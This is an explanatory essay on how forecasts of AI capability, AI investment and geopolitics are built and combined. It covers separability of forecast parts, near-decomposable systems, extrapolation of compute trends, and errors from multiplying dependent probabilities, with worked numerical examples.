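# Combining technology, capital and geopolitical analysis in forecasting AI development

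## Three ways of forecasting AI, and what each holds fixed

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, at what cost and under whose control. Researchers in and around AI companies extend trends in what the systems can do. Banks and ratings agencies project how much firms will spend on them and earn from them, while policy institutes and political-risk analysts study what governments will permit, fund or block. Each group has to make assumptions about the other two subjects, and it usually assumes that they will continue as before. This is often a reasonable simplification, but it fails when one of those subjects is already about to change, or when the predicted development would itself change it.

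### What goes into an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting each next word in a huge body of text. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right word more probable. Training and running AI systems takes computing power, or compute, which analysts count in operations, chips or megawatts. The number of operations in training grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of parameters. The methods used to train and run a model, called algorithms, determine how much ability a given amount of compute yields.

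Companies pay for compute largely through capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the biggest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Before they can train models, they must turn this money into processors, memory and a supply of electricity, which can be slow. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian account of research by the ratings agency Moody's, the wait for a grid connection is up to ten years in some European hubs. Governments influence this process by granting or refusing permission for buildings and power lines, subsidising chip factories, and imposing export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or computing services to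 named countries or firms.

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied a standard one to AI research:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of research, which Douglas and Verstyuk measured in papers, patents or scores on standard tests (benchmarks). K is the stock of computing equipment, L the number of researchers, and A a productivity term that covers everything else. The exponent α is how strongly output responds to computing. They took it from American industry statistics instead of fitting it to the history of AI. Research organisations pay their staff about 80 percent of the value they add, which leaves 0.20 for α. With staff numbers constant, doubling K then raises Y by a factor of 2^0.2, or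 about 15 percent, so output doubles once for every five doublings of computing. Computing has doubled roughly every two years, and papers and patents roughly every ten, as the formula implies. Benchmark measures have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, so the formula fits them much less well.

To estimate K, Douglas and Verstyuk multiplied each year's investment in computing by the computing speed a dollar bought, added up the years and subtracted depreciation. They then assumed that a constant share of this computing went to AI. That made the share exogenous (fixed by the modeller) rather than endogenous (determined by the model). They gave reasons to doubt that it was constant, since the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Their formula also has no term for state permission,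 so a blocked chip sale could enter only after the event, as a smaller K.

### Technology forecasts

A technology forecaster extends a measured series to a future date. The series is typically training compute, benchmark scores or the length of task a model can complete. The best-known series of task lengths comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from METR's November 2026 update that this length had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

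Turning such a series into a date takes several steps. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, first estimates how much "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an AI would need before a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based that requirement on METR's task lengths. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to base it on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how long that factor minus one takes to double, then extend the curve to the level of full automation. They also tried using AI companies' revenue as a gauge. To convert the requirement into a date, the modeller also needs a growth rate for effective compute, which takes budgets and chip supply into account.

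On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The group's forecast had changed sharply since August, when Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50 percent.

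A METR study of Anthropic changed their minds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

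Lifland and his co-authors attach a condition to the 2027 date, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which openly leaves politics out of the forecast. The condition does not cover a shortage of chips or money. METR had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. Others doubt the date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50 percent and expected a longer wait if companies or governments limited the pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questioned the trend itself, arguing that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and that OpenAI's data on its own research work showed much slower growth in task length between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

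### Capital forecasts

Financial analysts use companies' spending plans, order books, cash flow and debt to forecast capital expenditure, revenue and returns. For fast-growing AI companies, the revenue figure is often a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company with $2 billion of revenue in one month has a run rate of $24 billion, regardless of how much revenue it later records.

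Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* reports that on 2 November 2026 the Swiss bank UBS forecast AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. UBS said it would reassess these numbers if better algorithms sharply cut the need for compute, larger investments stopped producing better models, or financial conditions made the hyperscalers less willing to spend. The first two triggers concern technology, so the spending forecast assumes a path of capability. Export controls are not among the triggers that Asianet Newsable lists. UBS's chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, does include domestic politics in his outlook. He thought public opposition to data centres could delay some spending, according to *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

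Kapteyn himself put the hyperscalers' 2027 capex at $1.75 trillion. Within about a week, the same bank had two figures for that year, one for AI spending and one for the hyperscalers' total capex. Anyone who uses a capital forecast as an input has to check whose spending it covers and what the money is spent on.

Forecasters can also go wrong when they convert dollars to compute. 潘's *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测*, a Chinese news report from September, gives UBS's breakdown of spending. Spending on everything except memory chips falls from $631 billion in 2026 to $525 billion in 2027, while spending on memory, whose price has soared, rises by more than the total does. A technology forecaster who read the rise in total spending from $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion as 40 percent more computing would be badly wrong.

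### Geopolitical forecasts

Political analysts read laws, alliances, industrial plans and leaders' statements to project which controls will follow, which countries will align and who will lead. They tend to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. JPMorganChase Center for Geopolitics' *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025), published a year before the AI Futures and UBS forecasts, judged that state support, private innovation, energy investment and wide deployment would probably keep China a close competitor of the United States, and might make it the dominant power. It gave neither a probability nor a date. It supported the judgement with a measurement of the gap between the best American and best Chinese models on a public ranking, which shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

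That judgement rests on a fixed view of the technology. JPMorganChase Center for Geopolitics names semiconductors, critical minerals and electricity as the inputs that determine who can scale AI, which is right as long as progress continues to depend on scale. Two years earlier, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) at the research institute RAND put four scenarios to technologists, policymakers and scholars in *AI and Geopolitics*: American companies lead, the US government takes over, China springs a surprise, or governments and industry form an international consortium. They concluded that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear technology controllable, because data and computing power were widely available to companies of all sizes and the next breakthrough might come from smaller models. The two publications differ on how much leverage a government has over AI, mostly because they start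 from different assumptions about the technology.

### When a forecast has failed

A forecast can only fail if its author has said enough for someone else to grade it. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance" in AI. Chinese models have since come close to American ones, but whether this refutes the experts depends on what counts as a major new advance, and nobody had settled that. For forecasts that do permit a verdict, there are four ways to fail:

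- wrong level: the quantity on the stated date lies outside the stated range, or outside a margin agreed beforehand if the forecaster gave only one number
- wrong timing: the event or quantity arrives, but well before or after the stated date
- wrong direction: the quantity rises where the forecaster expected a fall, or the reverse
- overconfidence: over many forecasts, events happen less often than the high probabilities attached to them, or outcomes fall outside the stated ranges too often

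UBS's forecasts of AI capex for 2026 show an error of level. In November 2025, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* forecast $571 billion for 2026. By the middle of 2026 UBS expected $820 billion, and by November $1 trillion. UBS also raised its figure for 2025 from $423 billion to $506 billion, so part of the gap may come from a change in what the bank counted, and growth rates are safer to compare. The old forecast implied growth of 35 percent in 2026, while the newer estimates imply 97 percent, or about 45 percent excluding memory. Most of the miss therefore came from the price of memory, and a forecaster interested in computing power would judge the old forecast less harshly than an investor would.

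The same bank's longer forecast, UBS's *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution* (2025), predicted $1.3 trillion by 2030. The bank now expects to exceed that figure in 2027, which would make the earlier forecast too slow, though 2027 is itself still a forecast. *AI 2027* was too fast on one measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. By November, however, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI put Anthropic five months ahead of the same scenario, so whether the scenario was too fast or too slow depended on which quantity was measured.

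The February review also shows how omitting a factor can change the direction of a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow with it, before accounting for AI's contribution to research. By METR's estimate, that contribution was large enough to make progress speed up instead, at least at Anthropic. Lifland and Kokotajlo had flagged the omission, so the forecast would mislead only readers who assumed that compute and labour were the only factors.

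Overconfidence is harder to detect, because a single outcome rarely reveals it. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, that won't contradict Kokotajlo's 50 percent forecast for "before 2029". About nine in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90 percent should happen, but checking this requires many resolved forecasts.

All four failures can have either of two causes. One of the parts may have been wrong, as when an analyst misjudges next year's chip prices. Or the parts may have been sound and the forecaster joined them badly. For a forecast built from quantities there is a simple check after the event: replace each part with what actually happened and run the sum again. If the answer now comes out right, a part was to blame, and if it is still wrong, the rule for combining them was. (Probabilities need many cases before the check works, since one outcome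 does not reveal what its probability should have been.)

Douglas and Verstyuk's constant share is a small example of parts being joined badly. Even with the true investment and the true price of computing from 2010 to 2022, the calculation gives too little computing for AI at the end of the period, about a sixth of the real amount if Nvidia's revenue is a fair guide. With α at 0.20, that understates research output by a factor of about 1.4. The share presumably rose because AI had become worth buying chips for. If so, it depended on the progress that the formula was meant to explain, and no fixed value would have been right, so the fault lies in how the parts were joined and not just in the value chosen for one of them.

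A reader could make the same mistake on a larger scale with the forecasts of November 2026, by combining the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher in 2027 with UBS's $1.4 trillion of AI investment that year. Such a researcher might find algorithms that sharply cut the need for compute, which would be one reason for UBS to reassess its figure. Cheaper AI might instead bring in more users and still more investment, a possibility that UBS also allows for, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. And a government that saw the milestone coming would have a strong reason to impose a deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and his co-authors assumed would not happen. Each forecast may be sound under its own assumptions, but neither UBS nor the AI Futures Project has forecast the two outcomes together.

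## When a forecast can be split into parts

Anyone who reads the AI Futures Project's milestone and UBS's spending figure as a single forecast is treating capability and investment as separable, meaning that analysts can work out each one without the other and then combine them by a fixed rule. Whether they can safely do this depends partly on whether the parts are probabilities, inputs to production or quantities that change over time. Each kind has its own test, and a forecast can pass one test and fail another.

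### Three tests of separability

Two events are separable in probability, or independent, if learning that one has happened leaves the chance of the other as it was. The chance of both is then the product of the separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For quantities, such as next year's capex and next year's best benchmark score, the product rule has to hold for every combination of values. The probabilities of all these combinations make up the joint distribution.

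Two inputs are separable in production if an extra unit of one adds the same output however much of the other there is. A sum has this property:

Y = f(K) + g(L)

Douglas and Verstyuk's formula can't be split into a sum of separate contributions from chips and researchers, because an extra chip adds more output when there are more researchers to use it. But the formula is separable in percentages, because doubling the number of chips (K) raises output (Y) by the same percentage however many researchers there are. Forecasters rely on this weaker form of separability when they multiply a growth factor for compute by a growth factor for algorithms.

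Two quantities are separable in dynamics if neither appears in the equation for the other's rate of change:

dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y)

A forecaster can run each equation forward alone, over any period, if no equation depends on a variable that another one predicts. If a company sets next year's chip budget according to this year's revenue, the equation for chips includes revenue, so the forecaster needs both the chip and revenue equations to forecast chips.

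Suppose a company is building a data centre that will open with enough chips to use either 50 or 100 megawatts, and a grid connection of either 50 or 100 megawatts. The two levels are equally likely in each case, and the chip and grid outcomes are independent. An analyst can therefore estimate the probabilities separately and multiply them, which gives each of the four combinations a one in four chance. Production cannot be split this way, because chips need power and the site can run only at the smaller of the two figures. It runs at 100 megawatts in one combination and at 50 in the other three, for an average of 62.5. An analyst who averaged chips and power separately would get 75 for each and forecast 75, which is 20% too high.

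Now suppose the company is opening two data centres and wants to forecast their total power. Each is equally likely to run at 50 or 100 megawatts, but both are waiting for the same shipment of chips, so either both will run at 50 or both will run at 100. Production is separable here because the total is a sum. The average total is 150 megawatts whether or not the sites are independent, so an analyst who studied them separately would get the average right. But by multiplying the separate probabilities, the analyst would put the chance of a total of only 100 megawatts at one in four, when it is one in two.

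Neither example includes change over time. If the company orders next year's chips to fit this year's grid connection, the number of chips depends on power, and the error in a forecast of chips alone can grow each year.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

Hardly any two parts of an economy are strictly separable, so forecasters need to know how much error they introduce by ignoring a weak link. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) shows when an analysis of one part can ignore such links. It covers "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts have strong links inside them and weak links between them.

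Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate poorly. In his numerical example, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100 per degree of temperature difference, and through the wall between two rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours, each room is at almost a single temperature, close to the average of its cubicles' starting temperatures, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

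Someone forecasting a building's temperatures a few hours ahead can study one room and ignore the rest. A forecast for next week has to include the other rooms, but it needs only one thermometer in each, because by then the cubicles within a room will be at about the same temperature. Simon's general claim was that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. The long-run claim suggests that forecasters could join a technology model to a capital model by passing a few totals between them, such as yearly spending on compute in one direction and AI revenue in the other, without merging the models in every detail.

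The theory has conditions. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the approximation to the maximum degree of coupling between the parts, meaning how much a change in one part affects another. One strong link can therefore make a split inaccurate even if all the others are negligible. The original results also apply to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) found similar long-run behaviour in one kind of nonlinear system, but this is far from a guarantee that the theory holds for AI development.

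Simon believed that near-decomposability was common in nature and society, but he noted an exception in the economy. Most industries have strong links with only a few others, whereas consumption has strong links with nearly all of them. Investment seems to play a similar role in AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, describes investment as a key uncertainty that interacts with every other potential bottleneck. If this is right, the usual practice of having financial analysts study investment and other people study everything else separates the parts of the system that are most strongly linked.

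### Link strength and horizon

A short calculation turns the theory into a working rule. Suppose that y makes x grow by an extra fraction ε each year, and that a forecaster leaves this out. After t years the true x exceeds the forecast by a factor of

(1 + ε)^t ≈ 1 + εt

as long as εt is small. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of e can therefore ignore the link for about e/ε years. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a link worth 2 percent a year is harmless for about five years, and a link worth 20 percent a year for only six months. Whether to split a forecast thus depends on how strong the links are and how far ahead the forecaster is looking, and neither is enough to decide the matter alone. Forecasters seldom know ε, but they can ask how far their answer would move if the other subject turned out at the edge of its plausible range.

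Many links also act with a delay, so the parts can safely be forecast separately for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that buying tens of thousands of AI chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. If an investor funds such a factory in late 2026, it will produce no chips before late 2030. Until then, a forecast of output from new factories can ignore most good news about funding. Setbacks can take effect sooner, since a company can cancel an order and a government can stop a shipment within days.

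The rule is hardest to apply to politics, where the strength of a link can increase suddenly. A government that takes little interest in models that draft emails may intervene quickly when one can attack a power grid. The rule depends on the largest value that ε could plausibly reach before the forecast date. For a five-year forecast this may be very large, even though an estimate from last year's data would be close to zero.

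### The case for splitting

There are good reasons to keep the analyses separate even when they partly depend on each other. Specialists know things a generalist would miss. Someone who extends benchmark curves for a living, for instance, would probably have missed what UBS's analysts noticed about memory prices. A combined model can easily be worse than its parts if the person combining them replaces the specialists' numbers with their own.

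Splitting a forecast also makes errors easier to find. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test whole combinations would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 tries are enough. Published figures give forecasters similar feedback on individual parts of a forecast. Companies report their capex every quarter, so an analyst whose capex forecast was wrong can correct it without changing the technology forecast. If capability, investment and policy each have ten possible outcomes, a full joint forecast also requires 1,000 probabilities, compared with 30 for separate forecasts. Nobody has evidence for 1,000 separate numbers, so the forecaster has to simplify somewhere.

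The best argument for splitting a forecast is that a trend already includes the effects of past influences from the other subjects. If better models attracted investors, or a chip shortage delayed a data centre, the growth rate of training compute already reflects it. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds an allowance for eager investors counts their effect twice. Extending one series alone can therefore work even when the other subjects matter, as long as they keep affecting it much as they did before. The AI Futures Project mistakenly expected a slowdown when this condition failed. AI's contribution to AI research had grown too recently for older data to reflect much of it.

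### Epoch AI's argument for extrapolation

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, rests on this argument. Epoch AI proposes that the baseline for any forecast of AI's inputs should be the recent growth rate, which the forecaster should abandon only for an obvious reason. The report then proceeds in steps:

- Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Five more years at the lower rate would give the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025.
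- Growth on this scale would require hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars and about 10 gigawatts of electricity for the largest training runs. Epoch AI examined each requirement and found none that would clearly stop the trend.
- Once models begin to make progress on a benchmark, more compute usually raises their scores in a predictable way, so a forecast of compute yields a minimum forecast of capability.
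- Better models are worth more to customers, which gives investors a reason to pay for the next round of compute.

The last step leads back to the first, so Epoch AI does account for the interaction between technology and capital. It assumes that this cycle will continue at the same pace. As evidence, it points out that someone extending the trend in 2020 could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The trend also continued after the arrival of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that another breakthrough in algorithms would probably not disrupt the trend either.

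This is respectable evidence, though a single four-year test is not much of a track record. The baseline is also less precise than it sounds, because the difference between 4x and 5x annual growth compounds to a factor of three over five years.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, answered six arguments for a slowdown one at a time. Models might stop improving with scale, for example, but there was no obvious sign of it. Electricity might run short, but probably not before 2028, and developers could add solar panels, batteries or gas turbines. Each answer is plausible, but taking the objections separately also splits the forecast. Six obstacles with a 10 percent chance each would, if they were independent, leave a 47 percent chance that at least one of them appears. The best reply is again the record of the trend, which has continued even though a sceptic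 could have listed obstacles in 2020 too.

The forecast has done well since publication, though some of its estimates have been too low. Epoch AI expected the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Revenue at the leading AI companies had been tripling every year, and the report extended that rate to 2030. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in three months, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

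### Changes that would break the trend

A trend that already reflects past interactions between factors can still depend on something that has to run out. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. The difference came from OpenAI's rising share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, a 20 percent share that grows by a third each year passes 80 percent within five years. Soon after that, the two companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, a limit that OpenAI's growth curve alone doesn't show.

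The same arithmetic applies to the main forecast in *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI noted that a single leading training run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, which left room for training runs to grow faster than total capacity. With training compute growing fourfold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share reaches about 40 percent after five years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share passes 100 percent within five years. The lower end of Epoch AI's range is therefore just about feasible by 2030, but the upper end is not unless chip production accelerates or training runs last longer, and Epoch AI expected their length to level off.

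Growth can also alter the links behind it by lengthening lead times. When AI companies only rented chips, they could turn new money into compute almost at once. Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute now adds about a year of waiting, and that this would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The essay predicted a slowdown soon, but spending had not yet shown one in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. However, the longest delays in the essay apply to a company that needs about $300 billion of compute. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so its growth does not yet test the forecast at that scale.

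A rising share of GDP matters for a similar reason. AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or nearly 1 percent of the world's output and 3 percent of America's. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute, fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year. It thought such growth feasible only if AI itself began to speed up the economy dramatically. Three doublings would bring capex to about 8 percent of world output. At its 2026 size the industry could buy chips and hire electricians without much effect on anyone else, but at 8 percent it would compete with the rest of the economy for savings, power and workers. The data begin in 2010 and include no period when that happened.

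The source of the money could change even if the total stays on trend. Capex already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction boom. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) found that the largest AI companies were planning infrastructure well beyond their current profits and perhaps beyond what they could raise themselves, though its study of Anthropic suggested that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If lenders supply the next trillion dollars, compute will depend on credit markets in a way that the old data barely shows. A year of high interest rates may force a company that has to refinance its debt to stop building, while a company spending its own profits can carry on. A new source of finance could equally push growth above the trend.

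The historical trend gives the least warning about new laws, because it reflects the laws in force while it formed and cannot show how companies would respond to, say, a legal ceiling on the size of training runs. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic models in 1976, arguing that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For next year's compute, the risk may be small enough to mention and leave aside. A forecast for 2030 needs a probability that such a law will pass, which will depend on how capable the models have become by then.

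## Probabilities that depend on one another, and how to estimate them

Suppose a company's expansion plan depends on AI continuing to improve, lenders continuing to lend, and trade in chips staying open. Three specialists each study one condition and put its chance at 50 percent. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that all three depend on relations between the United States and China. In half of cases relations are good, and each condition has a 90 percent chance. In the other half they are bad, and each has a 10 percent chance. Every condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, so none of the specialists has made a mistake. But the chance that all three hold is now

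0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high. The chance that all three fail is also 36.5 percent. Mixed outcomes, in which one or two of the conditions hold, fall from 75 percent to 27 percent.

A company that needs all three conditions is more likely to succeed than it would be if they were independent. A company that can manage with any one of them is less likely to succeed, with a chance of 63.5 percent instead of 87.5 percent.

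Multiplying still works if each factor takes the earlier ones into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given that A has happened. If AI has kept improving, relations are probably good, which raises the chance that lenders keep lending to 82 percent. If both have happened, the chance of open trade is 89 percent. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, which is again 36.5 percent.

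Dependence can also lower a joint probability. Suppose rapid progress alarms governments, so that trade stays open in only 30 percent of the cases where AI keeps improving and in 70 percent of the others. If AI has a 50 percent chance of continuing to improve, open trade still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is 15 percent, rather than the 25 percent it would be if they were independent. If we know only that three conditions each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of all three could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent.

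### Ten factors and a forecast below 1 percent

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant roughly AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' own estimates of the chance that it would arrive by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4 percent. They required the technology to be in use on a large scale by that year, and they multiplied ten factors:

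| Step | Probability | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it yet |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take years of practice with feedback |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and may improve about 100-fold |
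| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved, but the trend is good |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, nearly impossible if it needs a billion |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Fears about jobs and security would push governments to act |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An advanced but expensive AGI might advise people to slow down |
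| War does not derail progress | 70% | AGI could provoke rival states, and China may invade Taiwan |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | Depressions are rare, and only some would cause a long enough delay |

The first five factors reduce the figure to 1.1 percent, and the five possible derailments cut that by a further 62 percent. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both men expected stunning advances within 20 years, so the low result doesn't come from a general doubt about AI.

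They conceded that a framework with ten factors was "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their factors is 58 percent. If it were 79 percent, the combined probability would be 10 percent, so fairly modest changes to each estimate can multiply the result by 25. The result therefore depends heavily on whether each estimate is as high as it should be given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

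### How conditional the estimates are

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this problem themselves and believed they had avoided it. They would have given the growth of chip and power production a substantially lower chance in a world not on its way to AGI. They rightly adjusted in the other direction too, increasing their estimates of the risks of regulation and war because governments and rivals would react to the technology.

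Some of the other factors look less conditional. They put the chance that no depression delays AGI beyond 2043 at 95 percent. They assumed one depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10 percent chance over 20 years, and a 50 percent chance that a depression would cause such a delay. This estimate relies on a historical base rate and doesn't take the nine earlier steps into account. If the world has already built the chips and power stations, investors have evidently kept paying for them, so a ruinous depression has probably not happened. The error is small here only because the factor is already close to 100 percent.

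A larger problem is that some of the probabilities depend on dates. In the online discussion of the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, one critic asked why slow learning should be an obstacle, since humans learn most physical skills within ten years and developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel. One of the essay's authors replied that practice in the real world would be a bottleneck, as it is for self-driving cars, but he agreed that this factor was "heavily entangled" with when AGI arrives. If the algorithms came in 2038, developers would have only about four years left for training.

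If the algorithms arrived early, engineers would have longer to cut costs and build factories, which would help with other steps too. The arrival date is therefore a shared cause. Suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that two later steps, otherwise independent, each have a 70 percent chance after an early arrival and a 10 percent chance after a late one. Each step has a 40 percent chance on average. But if one of them has succeeded, the algorithms probably arrived early, and the chance of the other rises to 62.5 percent. Both succeed in 25 percent of cases, compared with the 16 percent that multiplying the two averages would give.

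The amount of computation that AGI needs is another shared cause. On the essay's figures, chips would still be at least about a thousand times less cost-efficient than brains after 15 years of improvement. Running costs could then fall below $25 an hour mainly if AGI needed far less computation than a brain, and it would then also need far fewer chips. The 46 percent probability for chips and power should therefore assume these lower needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had raised the figure, but it is hard to tell whether they raised it enough, since they still considered needs of up to a billion wafers.

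The order of the factors matters because a war over Taiwan would also disrupt chip production. If the 46 percent estimate already includes the risk of such a war, multiplying by 70 percent counts that risk twice. If the estimate is conditional on peace, peace belongs earlier in the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in a footnote that a different order might make more sense for some factors, and thought this mattered more for their 2100 estimates.

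The critic in the same discussion also objected more broadly that the case was "unnecessarily conjunctive". It required success at every step, although a very good result in one area can make up for a poor one in another. For example, the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities has a one in two chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above their own averages is one in 32. The author answered that he and his colleague had multiplied conditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between steps, but they don't address the objection that some steps are optional. An AI that learned slowly might still automate AI research and so produce successors that learned everything else, which the author himself thought possible. The critic withdrew part of the objection because the estimate of running costs did allow for algorithms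 much more efficient than the brain.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this type of error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican nomination, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or 1.6 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, these numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver had probably judged the later stages with his old opinion of Trump, when he should have used the opinion he would hold after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

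Reluctance to assign high probabilities makes the error worse. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, the market price at the time corresponded to something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Forecasters who think 90 percent is too confident can push almost any estimate towards zero by adding stages. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake, where listing many obstacles, any one of which would be enough to cause failure, makes failure look nearly certain. The six obstacles in the previous section, each with a 10 percent chance, gave a 47 percent chance of at least one occurring, but if all six came from a single event, that chance would be 10 percent.

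By neglecting how their probabilities depend on one another, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have made their forecast ten times too low, but the corrected figure would still be below the judges' range. Setting all five derailment factors to 100 percent raises the result only to 1.1 percent. Raising fast learning to 80 percent, low running costs to 50 percent, and chips and power to 80 percent, with everything else unchanged, gives about 4 percent. Reaching the judges' range requires disagreeing with them about the technology, above all about how much computation AGI needs.

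### Conditional questions

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities directly. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, a tournament on a public forecasting website from October 2023 to December 2024, consisted of about 60 conditional pairs, one a week. In a conditional pair, forecasters give one probability for event A if event B happens and another if it doesn't. Together with the probability of B, the two answers determine the overall probability of A:

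P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

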